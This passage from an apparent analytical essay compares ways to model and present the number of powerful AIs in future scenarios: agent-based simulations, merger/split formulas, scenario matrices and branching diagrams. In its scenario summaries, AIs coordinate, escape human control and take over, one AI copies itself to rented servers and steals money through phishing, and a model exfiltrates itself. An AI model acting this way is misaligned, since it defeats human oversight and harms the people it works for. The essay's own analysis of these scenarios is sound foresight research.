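Openness also makes planning harder for the agents inside the simulation. In *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, Eck, Shah and colleagues (2020) study robots that fight wildfires and occasionally leave to refill their tanks. The robots can't communicate, so before a robot can predict which fire another robot will fight, it has to judge whether that robot is there.

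The naive method adds a "present or absent" variable for each neighbour to the description of the world. Each variable doubles the number of possible situations, so 40 neighbours multiply it by 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Eck and colleagues instead put each variable inside the robot's separate model of that neighbour, so the problem grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

A sampling method borrowed from opinion polling saves more work. A robot models a sample of its neighbours and assumes that the rest behave in similar proportions. If it has 50 similar neighbours, it has to model at least 34 of them to estimate what share will take a given action, with a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. For a margin of 20 points, 18 are enough. These shortcuts made it possible to simulate up to 50 agents, where earlier planners for open systems had managed about five.

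The shortcuts suit firefighting because it doesn't matter which robot puts out a fire. They suit a takeover scenario less well, because a sample of 34 AIs out of 50 would miss any particular one about a third of the time, and that one might be about to defeat the others. The agents in this study also only leave and return, and no new ones enter. Mergers would enlarge the problem further, because ten systems can combine into groups in more than 100,000 ways, compared with 1,024 combinations of which systems are present.

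### A policy for changing teams

*PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to act while both the team and its tasks change. A conventional learned policy has a fixed list of actions, such as "fight fire 1" and "fight fire 2", so it has no action for a new fire. Designers can reserve spare actions, but that limits how many new fires the policy can handle.

In PLATO, the actions available to an agent can change from step to step. At each step, the agent summarizes the current team's features by their mean, variance, minimum and maximum. A small neural network turns these statistics into a "query", and another turns each burning fire into a "key". The agent scores how well each key fits the query and converts the scores into probabilities of fighting each fire or doing nothing. When a fire goes out, its key is removed. During training, another network takes all the agents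 and fires as input and estimates how well things are going, but the agents don't use it after training.

The test was a simulated wildfire lasting 100 steps. Extinguishing a fire of size 3 earns 2³ = 8 points, and letting it burn out loses 8. The table gives average scores on a four-by-four grid for agents that trained on the same grid. DICG, DGN and MOHITO are earlier learning methods.

| Policy | No openness | New fires ignite, agents leave to refill | The same, with fires also spreading and refills less reliable |
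|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 12 | 229 | 149 |
| DICG | 12 | 129 | 74 |
| DGN | 12 | 83 | 64 |
| MOHITO | 12 | 42 | 34 |
| Always fight the strongest fire | 12 | 161 | 81 |

PLATO has an advantage only when the system is open. The simple rule of fighting the strongest fire also beat all three earlier learning methods in both open conditions, which suggests that those methods performed poorly under change.

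Transfer to grids the agents had never seen was less consistent. PLATO agents trained on a three-by-three grid did best on a five-by-five grid in all three conditions with openness. But those trained on a two-by-three grid scored only 14 on a four-by-four grid in the hardest condition, compared with 49 for DICG.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues defer changes in agents' goals and abilities to later work, and PLATO's agents leave only to refill. So the method helps an agent act well in a team whose membership varies, but it has no mechanism for two agents to merge or for one to destroy another. A model of polarity needs the number of agents to result from what the agents do.

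### Axelrod's tribute model

Political scientists have simulated such populations for decades. *Building New Political Actors* (Axelrod, 1995) models how states and empires could form out of smaller units. Ten actors sit in a circle, each starting with between 300 and 500 units of wealth. Each year, the program picks three actors at random, and each may demand tribute from a weaker neighbour. The neighbour either pays 250 units (or everything, if it has less) or fights. In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to a quarter of the other's wealth. Every actor gains 20 units at the end of the year.

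Suppose an actor with wealth of 400 demands a tribute of 250 from one with 300. Fighting would cost the target only a quarter of the demander's 400, or 100, so it fights. The demander loses 75 and would have done better by not making the demand. If neither side has allies, a target that can afford the full tribute pays only if the demander has at least 1,000.

Alliances depend on how committed actors are to each other. Two actors become 10 percentage points more committed when one pays the other or they fight on the same side, and 10 points less when they fight on opposite sides. When a neighbor goes to war, an actor joins the side to which it is more committed and contributes a percentage of its wealth equal to that commitment. Actors can reach distant targets only if every actor in between joins them.

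Axelrod defines a cluster as a set of actors who are all at least 50% committed to each other. In one run, the ten actors had only weak ties to their neighbours in year 25, but by year 50 they had divided into two clusters with no commitments between them. The number of agents had fallen to two if each cluster counts as an agent, but it was still ten if each original actor does, because wars in this model never eliminate anyone. The clusters behaved much like states, in that weaker members never rebelled against the strongest one and members acted together against outsiders, though no rule required them to do either.

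Across five runs of 1,000 years, fourteen of the fifty actors became very rich, and half of those had started with below-average wealth. A large initial fortune helped an actor make demands but also made it a tempting target. These results give only weak support for labelling by the starting configuration, at least for relative power.

The model also has no obvious end state. In runs of up to 10,000 years, large wars recurred and strong actors continued to rise and fall. In one run, the richest actor collapsed after more than 900 years because its commitments to weaker allies drew it into their wars. It contributed only 10% of its forces at first, but each joint war increased the share it committed to the next.

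Axelrod also let every actor reach every other, as navies can, and a single powerful actor tended to dominate. AIs on the internet arguably resemble navies more than neighbours in a circle, so this could be the most relevant variation for an AI scenario. However, the paper covers this variation in only two sentences, and an AI version would have to assume that the threat is extortion.

### Conquest on a grid

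*Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) simulates states that can absorb each other. The simulation starts with 900 small states on a 30-by-30 grid. Each state divides its resources among its borders and usually attacks a neighbour when it is about 2.2 times as strong on their shared border. The winner absorbs the loser's territory and taxes it, but distant provinces pay only about 20% of what they have. A state that loses its capital collapses.

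In the sample run, 66 states remained at step 500. Cederman then introduced a military technology that lowered the attack threshold by 10% and made victory easier for states that had it. Each state had a 0.1% chance of adopting it at each step. By step 10,000, six states were left, all with the technology.

The run ended with six states rather than one, even though provinces could never secede. Each survivor faced neighbours strong enough to deter an attack, and distant provinces yielded little tax, which limited the gains from further conquest. Cederman calls this balance "meta-stable" because decisions always involve some chance, so a longer run might have ended with fewer states. Which states survived was also largely a matter of luck. In further experiments, 30 reruns from the same 66 states produced quite different maps at step 10,000 for each size of technological change.

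Cederman built the model to explain why small wars are common and huge ones rare, not to predict how many states survive, so its final count of six is not a forecast. The fall from 900 to six still resembles the history of Europe, where there were roughly five hundred independent units at the start of the early modern period and about twenty by the later twentieth century.

Both simulations start with a fixed number of units and count the groups those units form. This method represents mergers and conquests well, but it cannot represent newcomers. AI scenarios need to include them because a company could train another powerful system at any time.

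### A minimal model for AI scenarios

A modeller has to decide what counts as one agent before writing any code. If projects count as agents, for example, copying a model must not create a new agent. Each agent then needs three properties: its share of total AI power, its mixture of goals, and its ancestry (the original systems that went into it).

Five events are enough to change the population.

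| Event | Chance per step | What happens to power | What happens to goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | *m* for each pair | The two shares add up | They blend in proportion to power |
| Conquest | *c* for each pair in which one agent has at least twice the other's power | The winner takes the loser's share | The loser's goals disappear |
| Split | *s* for each agent | The share divides at random | Each part keeps the mixture, with small random changes |
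| Entry | *e* for the whole system | The newcomer gets 1%, and the others shrink to make room | The newcomer brings its own |
| Shutdown | *d* for each agent | The others divide the share | The agent's goals disappear |

*Evolution of Descriptors in Open Multi-Agent Systems for Gossip Interactions and Beyond* (Monnoyer de Galland, Martin and colleagues, 2026) provides a convenient way to time such events. Its model has separate random clocks for arrivals, departures, replacements and meetings, and each clock's speed can depend on how many agents are present. One event happens each time a clock goes off, so the modeller doesn't have to decide what to do if A merges with B at the same instant that C conquers A.

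The model also needs a test for the decisive moment. One option is to use the first step at which AIs control more than half of the world's computing power. After that step, the modeller could set *d* to zero, because people can no longer shut anything down.

At every step, the program should record the number of agents, the effective number (which gives weak agents less weight), the largest share and the ancestry of each agent. It should also log each event with its date.

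### The average count

With only mergers and splits, a formula gives the approximate long-run number of agents. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a step brings *mn*(*n* − 1)/2 mergers on average, each of which removes one agent. It also brings *sn* splits, each of which adds one. The two balance when

*sn* = *mn*(*n* − 1)/2,

which gives

*n* = 1 + 2*s*/*m*.

With *s* = 0.05 and *m* = 0.02, mergers and splits balance at 1 + 0.1/0.02 = 6 agents. The count tends to settle at that level whatever the starting number, and to return to it after a disturbance. At ten agents there are 0.9 mergers and 0.5 splits per step, so the number falls. At three agents there are 0.06 mergers and 0.15 splits, so it rises.

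Conquest, shutdown and entry also change the level at which the population balances. If conquest were possible between every pair with *c* = 0.03, it would remove agents just as mergers do, and the level would fall to 1 + 0.1/0.05 = 3. Shutting down each agent with probability 0.03 would also lower it to 3, because *s* − *d* replaces *s*. Entry raises the level. Even if no agent ever split, 0.3 new entrants per step would balance the 0.3 mergers per step among six agents.

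With no splits and no entries, the count can only fall, and it ends at one. The average time that takes, starting from *n* agents, is

(2/*m*)(1 − 1/*n*).

For six agents and *m* = 0.02, that is about 83 steps. Starting with thirty agents adds only 13 steps, because a larger population has more pairs that can merge, so the early mergers happen quickly. The last merger alone takes 50 steps on average, so a scenario that begins with thirty AIs and ends with one would have two AIs for about half its length.

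### When only a few agents remain

The balance formula assumes the number of agents stays at its average, but in an actual run it fluctuates. Because the number of pairs that could merge grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, runs lose agents faster when the count is above the balance than they gain them when it is below. The true average is therefore lower than the formula gives.

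If events happen one at a time, the exact long-run average is

*λ* / (1 − *e*^(−*λ*)),

where *λ* = 2*s*/*m* and *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the entry rate. The table keeps *m* at 0.02. Its last column gives the average time for six agents to become one for the first time.

| Split probability *s* | Formula | True average | Share of time with one agent | Steps from six agents to one |
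|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 | 5.0 | 3% | 733 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 2.3 | 31% | 165 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.6 | 58% | 114 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 83 |

An error of one agent hardly affects the label when there are six agents, but it matters much more when *s* is 0.01. The formula then gives two agents, which suggests a lasting rivalry, but the simulated world has a single agent 58% of the time. Someone who reports only the average would describe a situation that usually doesn't exist.

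A bigger problem arises if a lone ruler would always suppress challengers, as the essay *Paths to singleton* argues. In the model, splits and entries then stop as soon as the count reaches one. Every run therefore ends with one agent, even with *s* = 0.05, where the formula gives a steady count of six. Reaching that end takes about 733 steps on average, or 61 years if a step is a month. For most of those years an observer would see about five AIs and could easily mistake that for the end state.

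The formula also ignores differences in power. Cederman's states stopped fighting when their neighbours became strong enough to deter them, so the chance of conquest was much lower among the last six than among the first 900. In the minimal model, conquest requires a two-to-one advantage, so it could also become less likely if the survivors were evenly matched. Or one agent could get slightly ahead, absorb a weaker rival and become strong enough to take the next. A modeller has to run the simulation to see which is more common.

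### How far the results depend on the rules

Axelrod calls the tribute model an "existence proof" that extortion plus a tally of commitments can turn small actors into larger ones. An AI version could similarly show that a given set of rules leads to consolidation. The modeller could also find which rule matters most by changing one at a time.

The merger rule, for example, can determine whether the number of agents tends to return to a particular level. The minimal model gives every *pair* a chance to merge. But negotiating a merger might take so much attention that each agent can pursue only one at a time. If each *agent* starts a merger with probability 0.05 per step, both rules produce 0.3 mergers per step with six agents, so someone watching a world of six AIs couldn't tell them apart. With twelve agents, the pair rule produces 1.32 mergers per step, while the agent rule produces 0.6,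 the same as the number of splits. Under the agent rule, the count therefore has no level to return to. It drifts up and down, and if a lone agent is permanent, the count will eventually reach one and stay there.

Even under the pair rule, observing the count isn't enough to estimate the probabilities, because the long-run average depends only on the ratio of *s* to *m*. Split and merger probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02 give the same average as 0.0005 and 0.0002, but with the smaller probabilities everything takes a hundred times as long.

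The number of actors in a model can also affect its conclusions. *Trilateral politics in hierarchy, war, and state formation* compares two-actor and three-actor models of states. Restricting the model to two actors tends to make war look more likely and peaceful integration less likely. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model of an AI attack has two AGIs and rules out bargaining between them. If the finding carries over to AIs, which nobody has tested, their model might overstate the chance that one AI destroys the other and understate the chance that they merge.

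Too few runs can also mislead. *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* reports that most earlier simulations of how large states evolved relied on a small number of runs. If a simulation ends with one agent half the time, an estimate of that frequency from five runs has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points from a thousand runs. Because Axelrod's five runs differed so much, they are better evidence that many histories are possible than of how common each one is.

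Running the program more often doesn't make its assumptions more realistic. Pepinsky, in *From Agents to Outcomes*, credits simulations of world politics with letting researchers explore alternative versions of the international system, but criticises them for neglecting what their assumptions imply about what exists and what can be known about it. For AI, those assumptions include whether a merged system is really one agent and whether it could ever split. A million runs with *s* = 0.05 would measure precisely how long six AIs take to become one at that rate, but would provide no evidence about whether the real rate is 0.05 or 0.01. Changing the rate from 0.05 to 0.01 is enough to reduce the result from 733 steps to 114.

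## Showing changes in number in scenario matrices

A simulation can produce thousands of histories, but most policymakers will read only a handful of scenarios. These are often presented in a scenario matrix, a grid that crosses two or more uncertain factors. If one factor is the number of powerful AIs, each scenario gets a single value for that factor, even if the number changes halfway through.

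### Making a matrix

Pierre Wack created the best-known version, which bears the name of the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, in the 1970s. A guide from UNDP, the United Nations Development Programme, gives the usual steps:

1. Choose two forces that could shape the future.
2. Define opposite extremes for each.
3. Write one scenario for each of the four combinations.

For example, crossing "fast or slow AI progress" with "one or many powerful AIs" gives four scenarios. According to Futuribles' *Scenario Building*, organisations often use such a matrix to check that a policy would work under a range of conditions. Crossing factors also stops authors from writing the same story repeatedly. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that 12 of the US Federal Emergency Management Agency's 15 national planning scenarios involved terrorism,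 which skewed the resulting list of what the government should be able to do.

The second step fixes the number of AIs. An author who writes the "fast progress, many AIs" scenario takes "many" as given. If the strongest AI then absorbs the others, the author must either end the story before that happens or leave the story in the wrong cell. UNDP advises considering how the forces influence one another, but a finished grid has no place to record that fast progress may reduce the number of AIs.

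One end of an axis can also combine two conditions that don't have to occur together. In UNDP's example, one end is "Rapid, equitable adoption" of AI and the other is "Slow, uneven adoption", so the axis leaves out rapid but uneven adoption. "Unipolar" has the same problem if it means both that one AI leads at the start and that one rules at the end.

### Snapshots and chains

*An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes *snapshot* scenarios, which describe a situation at one moment, from *chain* scenarios, which describe a development over time. In the invented case from the first section, "One AI rules the world in December" is a snapshot, and the mergers and conquests between March and December are a chain.

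Most AI scenarios describe a sequence of events, but a position in a matrix describes a single moment, so the reader needs to know its date. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) combines the two forms more carefully. Participants in its exercises respond to a national security crisis that is also a signpost on a path to a future transformed by AI. The crisis therefore has a stated place in a longer sequence, which a matrix cell marked "multipolar" usually lacks.

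The two-axis method has had critics for years. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) calls it a very good technique but says it is unfortunate that consultants use it by default when about two dozen others exist. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method: Grid or frames?*, argue that the method looks simpler than it is, because even practitioners from the same school interpret it differently.

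That question matters for polarity. If each cell is a claim about what happens, a scenario that starts with many AIs and ends with one is in the wrong cell. If the axes are only a way to start a discussion, a change in the number of AIs does little harm, but then nobody should use the cell to look up countermeasures.

### Which moment three AI matrices describe

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) crosses two kinds of AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes. In the first kind of development, several actors race closely, and in the second, one actor leads. The four outcomes are that AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because development halts. The work, written for the research organisation RAND, draws on 26 interviews with experts on AI and geopolitics.

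The rows describe the period of development and the columns describe the result, so this matrix already covers two moments, but it gives the number of actors only for the first. The table defines the rows by who leads development, whereas the introductions to the scenarios define them by who develops AGI *and retains control of it*.

The scenario "The AGI Coup" doesn't fit either definition well. It is in the one-actor row, but it starts with several companies racing to build AGI. Their AGIs then coordinate, escape human control and form a coalition that becomes the dominant power, so the scenario ends with one actor if a coalition counts as one. "The Corked Bottle" doesn't fit its column well. It is listed under halted development, but the United States and China both secretly continue at a much slower pace.

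Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their axes are not fully independent. Centralised development affects who gains power, and governments' decisions before and during development affect how centralised it is. Pavel and colleagues chose centralisation as an axis partly because American policy can influence it, for example through export controls on chips. That makes it useful to policymakers, but a factor that governments can change during a scenario is poorly suited to a fixed row.

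The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* positions five scenarios according to the speed of AI progress and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop advanced AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) contains the full scenarios and cautions that these dimensions "are not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate. The actor axis has no date, but it describes the development of advanced AI. Each scenario has one position, although it branches into two endings.

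The "Take-off" scenario has two endings that share one point on the chart but differ in the number of AIs, so at least one of them must finish at a different point. In "The Cognitive Revolution", many AIs still exist in 2032. In "Loss of Control", AIs with conflicting goals take over, negotiate for months and build a single successor, Descendent, whose goals are a weighted compromise between theirs. Because a few of the original AIs cared about humanity, Descendent spares an area of the Earth about the size of North America.

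Mengesha and colleagues also have a "concentrated or diffuse" axis, but it describes who can use or deploy an AI capability, regardless of who developed it. A model from one company that anyone could download would be concentrated on the Centre's axis and diffuse on Mengesha and colleagues' axis. For loss of control, they combine this axis with two other distinctions, whether the harm is tangible and whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively, which gives eight types of scenario.

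They don't say when in a story the concentration axis applies, and they publish the axes without the full stories, so readers can't check whether any story moves to another cell. One example in their introduction could do so. An unreleased model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented ones. Access is concentrated before the escape, but could be diffuse a week later if the copies spread or other people get them.

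An undated axis could affect their results. In a pilot covering 13 of 65 government capabilities, their ratings varied about as much between scenarios of the same threat type as between threat types. They take this as a sign that the axes matter more for planning than the threat type does. The evidence is thin, since nobody rated any capability more than twice, but if they are right, an outdated "concentrated" label could be a serious error.

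### Crossing the starting count with the final count

The most direct remedy is a matrix with the starting number on one axis and the final number on the other. The version below counts the independent decision-makers, whether states, companies or AIs, that control the most advanced AI at the time.

| | One at the end | Several at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | "The New '90s"; no example of an AI takeover | "Decentralised Mayhem", counted from mid-2027; no example of an AI takeover |
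| Several at the start | "Loss of Control", an AI takeover | "Multipolar World"; "Flash economy" is an example of an AI takeover |

In RAND's scenario "The New '90s", the US government takes direct control of AI development and foreign rivals stay more than a year behind. Counting companies would move the scenario to the bottom row, because many American companies use the same data centres to build AGI.

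The other three main examples are endings from the Centre for Future Generations. In "Decentralised Mayhem", one company builds a much more reliable AI agent in mid-2027. A rival matches it four months later and publishes its own model. By December, outsiders have removed the safeguards and uncensored versions are spreading online. But several companies are already competing when the story opens in 2025, so counting from the opening would leave the top-right cell empty. "Multipolar World" begins with competing companies and ends with three armed blocs.

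A taxonomy limited to AI takeovers would have an empty top row, because none of RAND's scenarios, the Centre's endings or the seven takeover scenarios Clarke and Martin compare begins with a single AI, ends in a takeover and gives a definite final number. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of AGI conflict produces both missing cases, but as a calculation rather than a story. The distinction between the two top cells still matters to policymakers. A RAND report on "decisive economic advantage" examines when an early lead in AGI becomes lasting dominance and when it is only a temporary head start.

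This matrix is easy to read, but it uses both axes for the number of agents, so other variables, such as speed and alignment, have to go into the text or a third dimension. A guide by FoAM explains that one uncertainty gives a line, two give a matrix and three give a volume, and recommends several separate matrices for anything beyond that. Adding speed to the starting and final counts would produce a cube with eight cells, which is hard to show on a page.

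Adding an axis takes more effort when each cell needs further work. If Mengesha and colleagues recorded concentration at both the start and the end, their eight loss-of-control scenarios would become 16. Rating all 65 capabilities against them would take 1,040 assessments per rater instead of 520, and the team only had time to rate 13 capabilities as it was. They could keep eight scenarios by dropping another axis, but would then lose a distinction such as the one between tangible and intangible harm.

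The matrix also omits what happens between the two counts. In the Centre's "Diplomacy" scenario, an AI called Nova copies itself to rented servers in several countries and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and theft, before its developer and the US authorities shut the copies down. Those copies would appear in neither the starting count nor the final one, even though the incident persuades governments to cooperate on AI safety.

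### Drawing arrows across an ordinary matrix

Arrows can show changes in number without removing a matrix's second factor. An author could draw each scenario on the Centre's chart of speed and concentration as a path instead of a point. A single straight arrow could not show "Take-off", because concentration in that scenario rises, falls and rises again on the way to "Loss of Control".

| Date | Who leads AI development in the story |
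|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Three American companies, with several Chinese developers a few months behind |
| Late 2027 | One American and one Chinese company |
| End of 2029 | More companies, as second-tier developers release superintelligent models |
| 2032 | Descendent, the AI that the others built to replace them |

An arrow from the first row to the last would suggest steady consolidation. A path with four dated points would show that competition increased in 2029, shortly before the AIs took over. The path could also fork in early 2030, when the story splits into its two endings.

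Arrows become hard to read as they multiply. Drawing all ten of the Centre's endings this way would take five forked paths on one small chart, and some would probably cross. The arrows' lengths would mean little, because the axes have no exact scale. A merger and a conquest would look the same unless labelled.

A matrix with only two boxes for the number of agents doesn't show some changes. In the Centre's "Big AI" scenario, mergers reduce five leading American companies to three, which by mid-2027 control about 85% of the world market for advanced AI. Five and three both count as "several", so the arrow would stay in the same box.

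### One matrix for each period

An author can avoid crossed arrows by drawing the matrix once for each date, with every scenario in its position on that date. A reader could then quickly see which scenarios had several leading developers in 2027 and which still did in 2029. The second factor, such as speed, keeps its own axis, and a scenario's position on that axis can also change between dates.

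The main drawback is that readers have to find the same scenario in each matrix and remember where it was before. Three periods and ten endings make 30 positions to compare. An author also has to fill every position, including those for dates the story skips.

Scenarios that end at different times cause another difficulty. Seven of the Centre's ten endings stop before 2032, so a matrix for that year would contain only three. Stages such as "before the takeover" and "after the takeover" would line the stories up better, but only if they include a takeover.

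Mengesha and colleagues could adopt this remedy with little extra work because they already divide each scenario into points in time. To rate a capability such as cutting off an AI's computing power, they look for the earliest point at which the capability is needed, a well-meaning government would know to use it, and it could reach its target. Raters could also record whether access is concentrated or diffuse at that point. If the model had one copy when it escaped and forty when the government found out, the rating would be based on forty copies, regardless of the scenario's label.

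### Branching diagrams

A branching diagram replaces the axes with a series of questions. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a translation of a 2018 paper in Japanese, draws a graph that leads from the present to four outcomes:

- *Upper bound*: machines never become able to operate without human instructions.
- *Ecosystem*: many autonomous AIs depend on one another, and none can improve enough to gain a decisive strategic advantage.
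- *Multipolar*: such an advantage is technically possible, but politics or interactions between AIs prevent anyone from gaining it.
- *Singleton*: one superintelligence gains it.

Six constraints determine which outcome occurs. The first two are whether machines can become autonomous and whether they can improve their own design. The next two are the physical constraints that computation uses energy and that developing better hardware requires time-consuming experiments.

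The last two constraints concern competition. Being slightly better at predicting rivals isn't enough to dominate them, because many prediction problems become disproportionately harder as they grow. An AI spread over a wide area also has to wait for signals to travel between its parts. Even at the speed of light, a signal takes about 67 milliseconds to get halfway around the Earth.

Takahashi's argument can be read as three questions:

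1. Can machines become autonomous at a realistic cost, or improve themselves until they are? If not, the result is the upper-bound scenario.
2. Can an AI keep improving until it gains a decisive advantage? If not, the result is an ecosystem.
3. Can people design AIs that don't keep acquiring resources? If so, the world may stay multipolar. If not, a singleton is more likely.

The multipolar scenario does not rule out a later singleton. Takahashi mentions shifts in power among developers or among the AIs, as well as terrorism. Luck could also be enough. If one AI happens to gain a lead that its rivals need a year to close, and it can make that lead decisive in nine months, its temporary advantage becomes permanent. If the graph is used to show polarity, it should therefore include an arrow from "multipolar" to "singleton".

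The ecosystem needs no such arrow because, by definition, none of its members can gain a decisive advantage. Takahashi says the possibility of a decisive advantage is the only difference between a multipolar world and an ecosystem of superintelligences. A matrix that recorded only "many" agents would not show this difference. A branching diagram can show both how many agents there are now and what could happen next.

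A branching diagram has less room than a matrix for factors that affect every branch. Adding "fast or slow?" to the eight sequences of "one" and "many" would double the paths to sixteen. A reader can easily follow any one path, but has to search the whole diagram to compare all the fast scenarios, which a matrix would put in one row.

Takahashi's branches also follow causes instead of dates, so the graph doesn't show whether a multipolar period lasts for a month or a century. An author could write dates beside the arrows, but would then need a separate arrow for each scenario in which the same events happened at a different speed.
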